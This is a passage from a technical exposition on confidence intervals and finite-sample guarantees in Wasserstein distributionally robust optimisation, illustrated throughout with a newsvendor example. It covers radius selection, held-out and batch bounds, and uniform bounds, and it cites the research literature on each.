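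In their ten-dimensional experiment, the true coefficients alternate between 2 and −1, so their norm is 5 and the constant at those coefficients is about 5.1. An analyst who doesn't know the true values might restrict the coefficients to vectors with norm at most 10. The lower end then requires a constant of about 10.05, which nearly doubles the margin.

The minimum of $\hat J(x)-L(x)\rho$ over the coefficients is also a valid lower bound on the optimal loss, and it doesn't need a common constant. But the problem isn't convex, because subtracting $L(x)\rho$ lowers the objective for large coefficients, whereas the usual penalty raises it. If $\rho$ is large enough, the minimum is minus infinity.

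The experiment has another difficulty. To simplify the formulas, Li and colleagues use a distance that lets inputs move but becomes infinite if any label has to change. The labels include normally distributed noise, so they vary continuously under the source distribution, while the sample contains only a few label values. Turning one distribution into the other therefore requires changing labels, which makes the distance between them infinite. No ball of finite radius around the sample contains the source, so the interval holds only for the ordinary distance, where changing a label adds a finite amount.

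With squared loss, both the data and the decisions need a bounded range. Suppose the newsvendor forecasts demand with a single number and the loss is the squared error. If the forecast and demand both lie between 0 and 100, the loss changes by at most 200 per unit of demand. With 100 observations, the margin is $200\cdot13.6$, or about 2,700, while the best forecast, 50, has an expected loss of 833.

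Neural networks combine these problems. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the output's Lipschitz constant, so a common $L$ exists only if the training procedure limits the size of the weights. The lower end must then use the largest constant that these limits allow, even if the trained network is much smoother. For the upper end, one can analyse the trained network alone, but one still needs an upper bound on its constant. A value of $L$ that is too low invalidates the interval at both ends.

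### The price of a global minimum

The proof of the lower end uses the fact that no decision has a sample average below $\hat J^*$. If a solver stops at a decision $\tilde x$ that isn't a global minimiser, $\hat J(\tilde x)$ is too high to serve as the centre of the interval.

For example, suppose a faulty solver returns an order of 40 for the five demands. This order has an average loss of 77.8 on the sample, so a radius of 6 would give an interval from 53.8 to 101.8. The upper end is a valid bound on the order's true expected loss of 80, but the lower end is invalid because it exceeds the optimal loss of 40.

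For a convex problem this is easy to correct, because most solvers also return a bound $g$ on the gap between the computed value and the minimum. The lower end then becomes $\hat J(\tilde x)-g-L\rho$. The best-case value is also a global minimum, so it needs the same care. Neither method's upper bound has this weakness.

When the decision is the parameters of a neural network, there is usually no useful proof of how far the trained network's loss is from the smallest possible training loss. If the loss can't be negative, zero is a safe lower bound on the empirical minimum, and a network that fits its training data perfectly reaches it. The lower end of the interval is then $-L\rho$, which is uninformative for a nonnegative loss at any sample size. The multiplicative tolerance has no effect, since any percentage of zero is zero. A network that fits perfectly therefore has only an upper bound,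 $L(\hat x)\rho$, which depends on the training data only through the network's Lipschitz constant.

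## Shrinking the radius below what full containment needs

The guarantees so far require a ball large enough to contain the source distribution $P$. A much smaller ball can be enough when the certificate only has to bound the expected loss of one decision.

If demand can take any value, the newsvendor's certificate is $\hat J^*+4\rho$, so it holds exactly when $J(\hat x)-\hat J^*\le4\rho$. With 100 uniform demands, $J(\hat x)-\hat J^*$ averages 0.8, has a standard deviation of about 2.4 and exceeds 4.7 in 5% of samples. A radius of $4.7/4$, or about 1.2, therefore gives 95% reliability. The distance from the sample to $P$ averages 3.1, so a ball of this radius almost never contains $P$. The smallest radius with 95% containment is 5.8, and the formula gave 13.6. If the radius is chosen for 95% reliability instead of by the formula, a margin of 1 takes about 1,600 observations instead of 295,000.

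Guo proves that the smallest radius with 95% reliability never exceeds the smallest radius with 95% containment, because a ball that contains $P$ always gives a valid certificate. In Guo's tests on portfolios of five assets, balls with a bootstrap radius contained none of 4,000 sources, according to a numerical approximation of the distance, but every certificate was still valid.

The newsvendor can't calculate the 1.2, because it depends on $P$. It also depends on the loss and the decision. If the shortage cost falls from 4 to 1, the margin at the same radius falls to 1.2, and the certificate holds in only about 68% of samples. At the original costs, the bound for an order of 0 holds in about 66%. With a ball too small to contain $P$, each such case needs its own proof, and so does any lower bound on the optimal loss.

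### The profile method

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy require only that the ball include some distribution, not necessarily $P$, under which the truly best decision $x^*$ is optimal. The profile of a decision is the shortest distance from the sample to a distribution under which that decision is optimal. They set the radius to the 95% quantile of the profile of $x^*$.

For the newsvendor, 80 is the best order whenever 80% of demands are at or below 80. Suppose only 75 of 100 observed demands are. Moving the next five down to 80 makes that order optimal. Demands are about one unit apart, so this takes a distance of about $(1+2+3+4+5)/100=0.15$. The number of demands at or below 80 is between 72 and 88 in roughly 95% of samples, so the 95% radius is about 0.3.

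The orders that are optimal for at least one distribution in this ball form a 95% confidence region for the best order, which runs roughly from the 72nd to the 88th smallest demand. But a radius of 0.3 adds only 1.2 to the empirical minimum, and the resulting certificate holds in only slightly more than half of all samples.

Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, develop the large-sample theory for balls of type 2. The loss must be twice differentiable and convex in the decision, and the best decision must be unique. The radius should shrink like $N^{-1/2}$. If it shrinks faster, the robust and ERM decisions have the same limiting distribution, so robustness has no effect. If it shrinks more slowly, the robust decision converges more slowly than ERM's. The constant comes from simulation:

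1. Compute the ERM decision $\hat x$. For each observation, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the decision, $h(\xi_i,\hat x)$, and the derivative $D_i$ of that gradient with respect to the data.
2. Estimate the covariance matrix of the gradients, and form the function $\varphi(v)=\frac1{4N}\sum_i\lVert D_i^\top v\rVert_*^2$.
3. Draw many normal vectors $H$ with mean zero and this covariance, and compute $\varphi^*(H)=\sup_v\{v^\top H-\varphi(v)\}$ for each.
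4. Take the 95% quantile $\eta$ of these values and set the radius to $\sqrt{\eta/N}$.

If the newsvendor only forecasts demand and the loss is the squared error, the procedure gives a radius of $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of demand. This is the usual margin of error for a mean. With 100 observations the radius is 5.7, and the certificate adds about 360 to an average loss of 833. The average loss has a standard deviation of only about 75, so the added margin is far larger than an upper bound needs, though it was too small for the order quantity. The method calibrates the radius to the location of the best decision, and that location doesn't determine how far the average loss can be from the expected loss.

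### Bounds from the variation of the loss

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bounds the expected loss itself. The main condition on the source is a transportation-information inequality. For some constant $\tau$, every distribution $Q$ satisfies

$$W(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)},$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This holds for type 1 exactly when $\exp(a\lVert\xi\rVert^2)$ has a finite mean for some $a>0$. If the data lie in a range of diameter $D$, one can take $\tau=2D^2$.

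For one fixed decision, the bound follows in three steps.

1. Let $Q$ be a distribution under which the expected loss is lower than $J(x)$ by at least $\varepsilon$. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein bound, $W(Q,P)\ge\varepsilon/L$.
2. The condition on $P$ then gives $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)\ge\varepsilon^2/(L^2\tau)$.
3. By Chernoff's bound, the probability that the sample average falls $\varepsilon$ below $J(x)$ is at most $e^{-NK}$, where $K$ is the smallest divergence of any such $Q$. Hence it is at most $\exp(-N\varepsilon^2/(L^2\tau))$.

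Setting this probability to $e^{-t}$ gives, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$J(x)\le\hat J(x)+L\sqrt{\tau t/N}.$$

For convex losses on unrestricted data, the right-hand side is the worst expected loss over a ball of radius $\sqrt{\tau t/N}$. The dimension of the data doesn't appear in the rate.

Gao extends the bound to decisions chosen from the sample by applying it to a fine grid of decisions. If the decision has $d$ parameters and lies in a set of diameter $B$, this replaces $t$ with $t+d\log(1+2BN)$, and the gaps in the grid add a remainder of order $1/N$. For type 1, the theorem also requires that each loss reach its steepest slope far from the data.

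The table compares this radius with the one needed for full containment, for ten-dimensional data uniform on a cube of side 1, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference. The decision has ten parameters from a set of diameter 1, and the confidence level is about 95%. The middle column gives the lower limit from the earlier empty-space argument, which holds for every sample.

| Observations | Least distance to the source | Gao's radius |
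|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.228 | 0.398 |
| 10,000 | 0.181 | 0.143 |
| 100,000 | 0.144 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.114 | 0.017 |

In low dimensions, a smaller radius gains little because the containment radius already shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$. In Gao's newsvendor problem, where the order is a linear function of observed features, the radius includes an extra factor of $b/h$, the ratio of the two unit costs. With the newspaper's figures, a single constant feature and 100 observations, the radius is about 323, while the whole range of demand is 100.

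A finer argument by Gao removes the dependence on $d$ in some cases. For linear prediction with a Lipschitz loss and Euclidean distance, neither the radius nor the remainder depends on $d$. If the coefficient vector also has norm at least some $c>0$, slightly enlarging the radius removes the remainder.

Type 2 balls give a tighter measure of variation, because the margin is then approximately the radius times the root-mean-square slope of the loss instead of its steepest slope. At an order of 80, the newsvendor's loss has slope 1 on 80% of days and slope 4 on the rest, so the root-mean-square slope is 2. Gao's theorem for type 2 requires a stronger condition on the source and a loss with a Lipschitz gradient, which the newsvendor's loss lacks because of its kink.

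### Exact bounds up to a critical radius

Because of Gao's remainder, the robust value alone isn't quite an upper bound. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the remainder by working with the dual of the robust problem. The idea is easiest to see for type 1, where the worst expected loss of a decision $x$ is the minimum over $\lambda$ of the sum of $\lambda\rho$ and the average of $m_\lambda(\xi)$, the inner maximum at a data point $\xi$.

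1. Show that, with high probability, the best multiplier is at least some $\lambda_{\text{low}}>0$ for every decision.
2. Show that, for all decisions and all such multipliers at once, the sample average of $m_\lambda$ is at most $e_N$ below its expectation under $P$, where $e_N$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$.
3. Since $\lambda\ge\lambda_{\text{low}}$, the error $e_N$ is at most $\lambda e_N/\lambda_{\text{low}}$. Therefore
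$$\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N m_\lambda(\xi_i)\;\ge\;\lambda\Bigl(\rho-\frac{e_N}{\lambda_{\text{low}}}\Bigr)+\mathbb{E}_P[m_\lambda(\xi)].$$
4. The right-hand side is at least the worst expected loss over a ball around $P$ itself, of radius $\rho-e_N/\lambda_{\text{low}}$. If this radius isn't negative, the ball contains $P$, so the worst expected loss is at least $J(x)$.

The sampling error reduces the radius and leaves no separate term. Any radius left over covers some change in the distribution as well.

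Step 1 fails if the ball is too large. Suppose the order is 80 and demand cannot exceed 100. The loss is then largest, at 80, when demand is 0 or 100. Under the uniform source, the average distance from demand to the nearer end is 25, so in a ball of radius 25 or more around $P$ the worst expected loss is 80 and the multiplier is zero. For every other order, the loss is largest at one end only, and the average distance to that end is 50. The critical radius for this problem is the smallest of these distances, 25.

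Azizian and colleagues prove their bound for type 2 balls whose radius lies between a constant times $N^{-1/2}$ and about half the critical radius. The data must come from a compact convex set. The losses must be twice differentiable with uniformly bounded derivatives, and the mean squared gradient must be bounded away from zero over all decisions. The theorem also requires a growth condition near the worst data points. Without it, the upper limit on the radius is an unspecified constant. The other constants depend on $P$ and on the set of losses, and the theorem gives no way to estimate them.

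Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extend the exact bound to any continuous loss on a compact set and any continuous transport cost, which covers the newsvendor and networks with rectified linear units. Their theorem requires $\rho>\alpha/\sqrt N$, where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\rho$ is in units of transport cost. For type 1, the cost is the distance itself. For type 2, it is the squared distance, so the radius as a distance, $\sqrt\rho$, can shrink only like $N^{-1/4}$.

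Azizian and colleagues get the faster rate for type 2 by using the smoothness of the loss. For a smooth loss, the best multiplier grows like $1/\rho$ as the ball shrinks, which makes the correction in step 3 proportionally smaller. Le and Malick use a fixed $\lambda_{\text{low}}$, which also works for losses with kinks.

They also limit how loose the bound can be. If $\rho$ is at most a quarter of the critical radius minus $\alpha/\sqrt N$, then with high probability the worst expected loss over the type 1 ball exceeds $J(x)$ by at most $L(\rho+\alpha/\sqrt N)$.

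Le and Malick give a formula for $\alpha$ in terms of the largest loss, the complexity of the set of losses, the confidence level and $\lambda_{\text{low}}$, which depends on the source. For logistic regression they bound $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ from below by $\omega/(8(1+e^{D\Omega}))$, where $\omega$ and $\Omega$ are the smallest and largest norms of the coefficients and $D$ is the diameter of the data. At $D\Omega=10$ this lower bound is about $\omega/176{,}000$, and $\alpha$ grows at least as fast as $1/\lambda_{\text{low}}$.

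The theorem applies only above a certain sample size. For the newsvendor with orders between 0 and 100, that size is more than 30 million observations, whatever the units of loss and demand. The result explains why a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ can be enough, but it doesn't give the newsvendor a usable number.

### Quantile regression and general transport costs

Finding the best order means estimating a quantile of demand, so a theorem about quantiles applies to the newsvendor directly. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, study linear rules that predict a chosen quantile from $d$ covariates. They prove an exact bound for all linear rules at once and for every type of Wasserstein distance. The source needs only a finite moment $\Gamma$ of some order $s$ above 2, and the radius is

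$$\rho=c\,\frac{(\log(2N+1))^{1/s}}{\sqrt N},$$

where $c$ is an explicit function of the quantile level, $d$, $s$, $\Gamma$ and the error probability.

The constant is large. At a quantile level of 0.8 with one covariate, one of its terms is about 2,500, so the radius at 100 observations is above 249 in the unit used for demand. Measuring demand in a finer unit makes this term matter less but increases the term that contains $\Gamma$. The $\Gamma$ term also grows like the inverse square root of the error probability, so moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies it by more than seven.

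The paper's formula for the robust decision is easier to use. With unrestricted demand and a type 2 ball, the newsvendor's certificate is $\hat J^*+2\rho$, where 2 is the root-mean-square slope found earlier. The robust order is the ERM order plus $0.75\rho$.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, keep the radius fixed as $N$ grows. They estimate the optimal worst-case loss, which matters when an adversary will alter the inputs in use. Their transport costs can be zero for moving an input up to a distance $\delta$ and grow beyond it, while the label stays fixed. For losses between 0 and $M$ that are Lipschitz in the input, they prove that the sample's robust value falls below the optimal worst-case loss by more than $2D_N+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\exp(-2\varepsilon^2N/M^2)$,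 and the same bound holds for exceeding it by that much. The term $D_N$ measures the complexity of the set of losses and, under suitable conditions, shrinks to zero. If $M=1$ and $N=1{,}000$, then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.04 at 95% confidence for each side.

| Result | What it bounds | Losses | Remainder | Constants from the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile method | location of the best decision | smooth, convex in the decision | valid only in the large-sample limit | yes, by simulation |
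| Gao | expected loss of every decision | Lipschitz (type 1) or smooth (type 2) | order $1/N$, up to logarithms | only with known limits on the source |
| Azizian and colleagues | expected loss of every decision | smooth, bounded data | none | no |
| Le and Malick | expected loss of every decision | continuous, bounded data | none | partly; $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ and the critical radius depend on $P$ |
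| Zhang and colleagues | expected loss of every linear rule | quantile loss | none | only with a known bound on $\Gamma$ |
| Birrell and Shen | optimal worst-case loss at a fixed radius | bounded, Lipschitz in the input | $2D_N+\varepsilon$ | given $M$ and the complexity term |

### Choosing the radius from data

Since the theoretical constants are unknown or too large, practitioners usually choose the radius from data. Gao notes that cross-validation is the common choice. It aims at a good decision:

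1. Split the sample into, say, five folds, and list some candidate radii.
2. For each radius, solve the robust problem on four folds and compute the average loss of the decision on the fifth. Repeat this with each fold left out in turn.
3. Choose the radius with the smallest average loss, and solve the robust problem on the whole sample with it.

This procedure doesn't check whether the certificate is an upper bound. For a newsvendor with unrestricted demand and a type 1 ball, it also can't distinguish the candidate radii, because every radius leads to the same order. Guo found all seven candidate radii tied in every validation case. If the newsvendor breaks the tie by taking a radius of zero, the certificate is the empirical minimum, which is a valid upper bound in only about 36% of samples of size 100.

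A bootstrap can aim at reliability instead:

1. Draw $N$ observations from the sample with replacement, and set aside those that the draw missed, about 37% of the sample.
2. For each candidate radius, compute the robust decision and the certificate on the resample, and the decision's average loss on the observations set aside.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times. For each radius, record how often the certificate was at least as large as the average loss on the observations set aside.
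4. Choose the smallest radius at which this happened in at least 95% of the repetitions, and compute the certificate on the whole sample with it.

Choosing the radius this way has no finite-sample guarantee either. The resamples come from the empirical distribution, so a rare large loss absent from the sample is absent from every resample. The comparison is also noisy. With 100 demands, the average over about 37 days has a standard deviation of 3.8, compared with 2.3 for the whole sample, and this noise tends to make the chosen radius larger than the newsvendor needs.

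Split-conformal calibration does have a finite-sample guarantee, but it needs data from other problems. Imagine a distributor that sells many newspapers, some with sales records so long that their demand distributions are practically known. Guo's procedure is as follows:

1. Use one group of these titles to fit a rule that predicts, from features of a short sample, how far the sample is from its source.
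2. For each of $T$ further titles, compute the actual distance and subtract the prediction.
3. Sort these $T$ differences and take the one in position $(T+1)\times0.95$, rounded up.
4. For a new title, set the radius to the prediction plus this difference, or to zero if the sum is negative.

With 99 calibration titles, step 3 picks the 95th smallest difference. With fewer than 19, the position lies beyond the end of the list and the radius is infinite. The ball for the new title contains its source with probability at least 95% if the calibration titles and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new difference is then equally likely to take any of the $T+1$ ranks, apart from ties. If the distances are uncertain, the distributor can use upper bounds on them, but any probability that the new title's bound is wrong must be subtracted from the 95%.

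The 95% is an average over titles, so the rate may be lower for some kinds, such as titles with erratic demand. The guarantee also doesn't extend to successive periods of a single title's sales, because a trend or a sudden change breaks exchangeability.

This procedure adapts its radius to the kind of problem but still aims at containment. A less conservative version replaces the distance in step 2 with the smallest radius at and above which the certificate holds. The same ranking argument then gives a 95% guarantee for the certificate directly. As Guo notes, this radius depends on the loss and the allowed decisions, so the distributor would have to recalibrate if the shortage cost changed.

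## Shorter two-sided intervals from held-out data, batches and uniform bounds

The Lipschitz interval around the empirical minimum allows for every way a sample can differ from the distribution it was drawn from. But an interval for an expected loss only has to allow for the error in an average, and the average of 100 independent losses is usually close to its expectation, whatever the dimension of the data. Intervals that use this fact directly need neither a Wasserstein radius nor a Lipschitz constant for the loss as a function of the data.

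### Held-out loss of a fixed decision

Suppose the newsvendor chooses an order of 80 and then records demand for 100 more days. The new demands are held-out data because the newsvendor did not use them to choose the order. The 100 losses are independent draws from a distribution with mean $J(80)=40$, so any standard confidence interval for a mean applies.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid at every sample size. If the loss of a decision $x$ always lies in a range of width $c$, the average $\hat J(x)$ over $N$ held-out observations satisfies

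$$P^N\bigl\{|\hat J(x)-J(x)|\ge t\bigr\}\le 2e^{-2Nt^2/c^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\beta$ gives a half-width of $c\sqrt{\log(2/\beta)/(2N)}$. With an order of 80, the daily loss lies between 0 and 80, so the half-width at 95% confidence is 10.9. With an order of 71, the daily loss can reach 116, and the half-width rises to 15.8.

The central limit theorem gives a shorter interval, $\hat J(x)\pm1.96\,s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the held-out losses. For the newsvendor, $s$ is about 23.1, so the half-width is 4.5. Reducing the half-width to 1 takes about 2,050 days of data with this interval, 11,800 with Hoeffding's and 295,000 with the Lipschitz interval.

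The shorter interval is only approximate, and it can fail badly when large losses are rare. If a decision loses 1,000 on one day in a thousand and nothing otherwise, its expected loss is 1. About 90% of samples of 100 days contain no loss, and the interval then runs from 0 to 0. Hoeffding's interval avoids this because the user must supply the range of possible losses. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (Takatsu and Kuchibhotla, 2025) notes, citing a 1956 result of Bahadur and Savage, that a finite-sample guarantee is generally impossible without some such restriction on the distribution.

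Neither half-width depends on how complicated the decision is. For a neural network with a loss of 1 for each misclassified input and 0 otherwise, 10,000 held-out inputs give a Hoeffding half-width of 1.4 percentage points, however many parameters the network has.

### Why the training data cannot serve twice

Both intervals require a decision that does not depend on the observations being averaged. Violating this requirement does little harm with a single order quantity and 100 days. The empirical minimum averages 39.6 and the expected loss of the ERM order averages 40.4, so adding the one-sided normal margin of 3.8 to the empirical minimum gives an upper bound that holds in about 89% of samples instead of 95%.

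The problem gets worse as the decision rule becomes more flexible. Suppose the newsvendor records the temperature to many decimal places and orders whatever sold on the past day with the closest temperature. On the training data every day is its own closest match, so the loss is 0 on all 100 days and the normal interval runs from 0 to 0. If temperature is unrelated to demand, the rule orders a random past demand on each new day, and its expected loss averages 83.3.

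Choosing a model on held-out data can bias the estimate of its error in the same way. Suppose twenty networks all have an error rate of 10%, and their errors on 1,000 held-out inputs are independent of one another. The lowest of the twenty observed error rates is then about 8.2% on average. Hoeffding's inequality still gives valid intervals if each network gets a twentieth of the error probability, which makes the intervals about a third wider. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds random noise to the selection step and corrects the estimate for the selection, which gives shorter intervals than existing methods. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on the target, and treats the regret of the chosen option separately from the over-optimism of its estimate. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets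 for the best model* (2025) addresses which model is best rather than how good the winner is, and its large-sample guarantee holds for any number of models.

Splitting the data also requires that the loss of the chosen decision can be observed in the held-out part. A shop that has always ordered 60 copies records only its sales, so it records 60 whenever demand is higher. If it treats sales as demand, the held-out loss of ordering 60 averages 18, while the true expected loss is 50, and collecting data for more days does not close this gap.

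*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how common a related error is. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies, 53 estimated the unobserved outcomes with a predictive model. In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, where no policy could beat random assignment, the model-based methods still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Fitting a second model on separate data does not help if both models share a bias, because the optimiser selects the cases in which the bias looks like a gain.

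### A lower bound from batches

Held-out data bound the expected loss of a chosen decision on both sides, but they do not say whether a better decision exists. That takes a lower bound on the optimal loss, and the optimism of ERM supplies one. For any sample and any fixed decision $x$, the empirical minimum is at most the sample average of $x$: $\hat J^*\le\hat J(x)$. Taking expectations over samples gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat J^*]\le J(x)$. This holds for every $x$, including the best one, so

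$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J^*]\le J^*.$$

The proof doesn't assume convexity or continuity, so it also covers whole-number decisions. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, also prove that the bias never grows with the sample size. The average loss over $N+1$ observations equals the mean of the $N+1$ averages that leave one observation out. Minimising each of those averages separately gives a mean no larger than minimising them together with a single decision, so the expected minimum for $N$ observations is at most that for $N+1$. The newsvendor's values of 33.3, 38.1 and 39.6 for 5, 20 and 100 days follow this pattern.

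Turning the inequality into a confidence bound requires an estimate of $\mathbb{E}[\hat J^*]$ with a known error. Mak and co-authors proceed as follows.

1. Divide the data into $m$ separate batches of $k$ observations.
2. Solve the ERM problem on each batch, which gives $m$ independent minima.
3. Compute the mean of the minima and their standard deviation $s_m$.
4. Subtract $t\,s_m/\sqrt m$ from the mean, where $t$ is the quantile of Student's distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

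The table applies this to 100 days at 97.5% confidence, with the true standard deviation of a batch minimum in place of $s_m$.

| Batches | Days per batch | Average batch minimum | Typical lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 33.3 | 28.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 36.4 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 38.1 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 39.2 | 9.8 |

Larger batches reduce the bias, but there are then fewer of them, which makes the standard deviation harder to estimate. Lam and Qian (2018), in *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging*, ease this trade-off by reusing observations. They draw many random subsets of size $k$ from the whole sample, average the resulting minima, and estimate the standard error from the covariance between each observation's presence in a subset and the subset's minimum. With subsets of 20 days, the average is still 38.1 and the standard error is at most 2.3, so the lower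 bound is about 33.5. This method requires solving hundreds of ERM problems instead of five.

If the data come from a simulator rather than past sales, the user can also choose how to draw them. Chen, Lim and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Sample Average Approximation Solutions with Negatively Dependent Batches*, construct batches whose errors tend to cancel, which reduces the variance of the lower bound.

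RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, reduce the computation. They resample the data $B$ times, recompute the subset average each time, and measure how far the new averages spread around the original one. Student's distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom then gives a valid large-sample interval even for $B=1$, although the interval is much shorter for $B=5$. They suggest using about $0.75N$ subsets for each average.

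Their interval is two-sided, but its target is the expected minimum for subsets of size $k$, not the optimal loss $J^*$. In the newsvendor example with subsets of 20 days, the target is 38.1, so as data accumulate the interval shrinks towards 38.1 and excludes the optimal loss of 40. Its lower end remains a valid lower bound on $J^*$, but its upper end bounds only the expected minimum, which is not a quantity the newsvendor cares about.

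### Bounding the regret

Suppose the newsvendor has 200 days of sales. He uses the first 100 to choose an order by ERM and, after splitting them into ten batches, to compute the lower bound of 31.0. The other 100 give an upper bound on the expected loss of that order, typically about 45.0. Each bound fails about 2.5% of the time, so both hold with about 95% confidence, and the regret is then at most 14.0. With the same 200 days, the Lipschitz interval only guarantees that the regret is at most 76.8.

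The bound improves if the two estimates share their data. For a candidate order $x$ fixed in advance, the gap on each held-out batch is the average loss of $x$ minus the batch minimum. The gap is never negative, and by the inequality above its expectation is at least the regret of $x$. A run of expensive days raises both terms, so the subtraction removes most of the noise. For an order of 80 and ten batches of ten days, the gap averages 3.6 with a standard deviation of 4.9, giving a 95% bound of about 6.5. The true regret is zero, so the average gap is entirely bias, and the rest of the bound is the margin for sampling error.

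Mak and colleagues compared the two versions on four planning problems whose distributions they could sample at will, using 30 batches in each. For a freight carrier with costs of about 254,000, the 95% bound on the regret was 2,616 with separate data and 187 with shared data. The shared-data bound was at most 0.2% of the total cost in three of the problems, but it was 8% in the fourth, a telecommunications network, even with batches of 1,000 observations.

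*Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) introduced a procedure that can replace the thirty optimisation problems with one. It treats the whole held-out sample as a single batch and estimates the error from the day-by-day differences between the losses of the candidate and of the ERM decision on that sample. Suppose the candidate is 80 and the ERM order on the 100 held-out days is 84. The gap is about 0.4 and the differences have a standard deviation of about 8, so the 95% bound on the regret is $0.4+1.645\cdot0.8$, or about 1.7.

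This bound can be too small when the two orders happen to agree. If the candidate is 70 and the held-out ERM order is also close to 70, the estimated regret is almost zero, although the true regret is 2.5. Lam and Qian point out another weakness, which is that the estimated error depends on which decision ERM picks when several nearly optimal decisions have very different variances.

Like the lower end of the Lipschitz interval, all these lower bounds require the true minimum of the average loss, here on each batch.

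### Uniform bounds

A uniform bound controls the error of the sample average for all allowed decisions at once, so it permits the newsvendor to choose and evaluate an order on the same data. If $|\hat J(x)-J(x)|\le\Delta$ for every $x$, the argument behind the Lipschitz interval carries over with $\Delta$ in place of $L\rho$:

$$\hat J^*-\Delta\le J^*\le J(\hat x)\le\hat J^*+\Delta .$$

For $K$ possible decisions, the simplest route is to apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with an error probability of $\beta/K$. The half-width for a decision whose loss has range $c$ becomes

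$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\beta)}{2N}} .$$

A newsvendor who can order any whole number from 0 to 100 has $K=101$. With 100 days of data, covering all 101 orders raises the half-width at an order of 80 from 10.9 to 16.3. The half-width differs between orders because their losses have different ranges, so the lower end of the interval is the smallest value, over all $x$, of $\hat J(x)$ minus the half-width at $x$. If the sample averages match the expected losses, the interval runs from about 17 to 56. The interval from the Wasserstein ball with demand capped at 100 ran from 11.4 to 59.6, and its upper end did not apply to the order of 80.

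The half-width depends on the number of decisions only through its logarithm, but that number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A shop with ten newspaper titles has $101^{10}$ possible combinations of orders. At 80 copies of each title, the half-width for the total loss is about 399, nearly as large as the optimal total of 400. Bounding each title separately reduces the half-width to 184. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the margin for its error rate stays above 1 until there are 11 million training inputs.

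For decisions that vary continuously, the same argument applied to a fine grid gives a margin that scales roughly like $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $d$ parameters. Unlike a containment radius, this margin depends on the dimension of the data only through $d$. Li and colleagues made the corresponding change in their 2026 follow-up, where the sampling error shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ when the data and decisions are bounded, whereas their 2024 interval had the slow Wasserstein rate.

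The factor of $d$ is sometimes avoidable for the optimal loss, but not for the loss of the ERM decision. Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2016) prove this in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* for losses that are convex in the decision. Let $x^*$ be the best decision under the source, and let $g$ and $\hat g$ be the gradients at $x^*$ of the expected loss and the sample average loss.

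1. The empirical minimum is at most $\hat J(x^*)$, which is the average loss of one fixed decision.
2. By convexity, $\hat J(x)\ge\hat J(x^*)+\hat g^\top(x-x^*)$ for every $x$.
3. Because $x^*$ is optimal, $g^\top(x-x^*)\ge0$, so $\hat J(x)\ge\hat J(x^*)-\lVert\hat g-g\rVert_*\lVert x-x^*\rVert$.

The empirical minimum is therefore close to $J^*$ once the sample averages of the loss and its gradient are accurate at the single point $x^*$. With Euclidean distance, the number of observations needed does not grow with $d$. Guigues and co-authors also construct problems in which $N$ is at most $d$ and ERM returns, with probability at least 63%, a decision whose regret does not shrink with $N$. In these problems, the empirical minimum accurately estimates the lowest possible loss, but the ERM decision does not achieve it.

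Their interval needs constants that bound the tails of the loss and its gradient, and there is no general way to estimate these from data. For the newsvendor with orders between 0 and 100, 100 days of data and the smallest valid constants, the interval extends from 38 below the empirical minimum to about 150 above it. On the linear problems that Guigues and colleagues use as a benchmark, its width is two to eight times the smallest that any method can guarantee. The theorem is most useful when $d$ is large and the tails are known.

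### Exact large-sample intervals by reweighting

If the best decision is unique and the loss varies smoothly enough with the decision, the empirical minimum behaves in large samples like the average loss of the best decision. The normal interval around it, $\hat J^*\pm1.96\,s/\sqrt N$, then covers the optimal loss with probability tending to 95%. For the newsvendor with 100 days, this interval is about $39.6\pm4.5$. The optimism is a smaller effect. *Asymptotic analysis of sample average approximations for optimal control problems* (2026) derives a correction of order $1/N$, which agrees with the newsvendor's average bias of $-40/(N+1)$.

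If several decisions tie for best, the bias shrinks no faster than the margin. One of RoyChowdhury and Lam's test problems has ten options whose losses have standard deviation 1, five with an expected loss of 0 and five with 0.1. In large samples, the empirical minimum is approximately the lowest of five independent averages. It therefore lies about $1.16/\sqrt N$ below the true optimum on average, and the normal interval misses the optimum about 12% of the time.

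Duchi and colleagues obtain an interval of the same length by robust optimisation. Their set contains only distributions that reweight the observed points. With one common choice of divergence, the weights $p_i$ must satisfy

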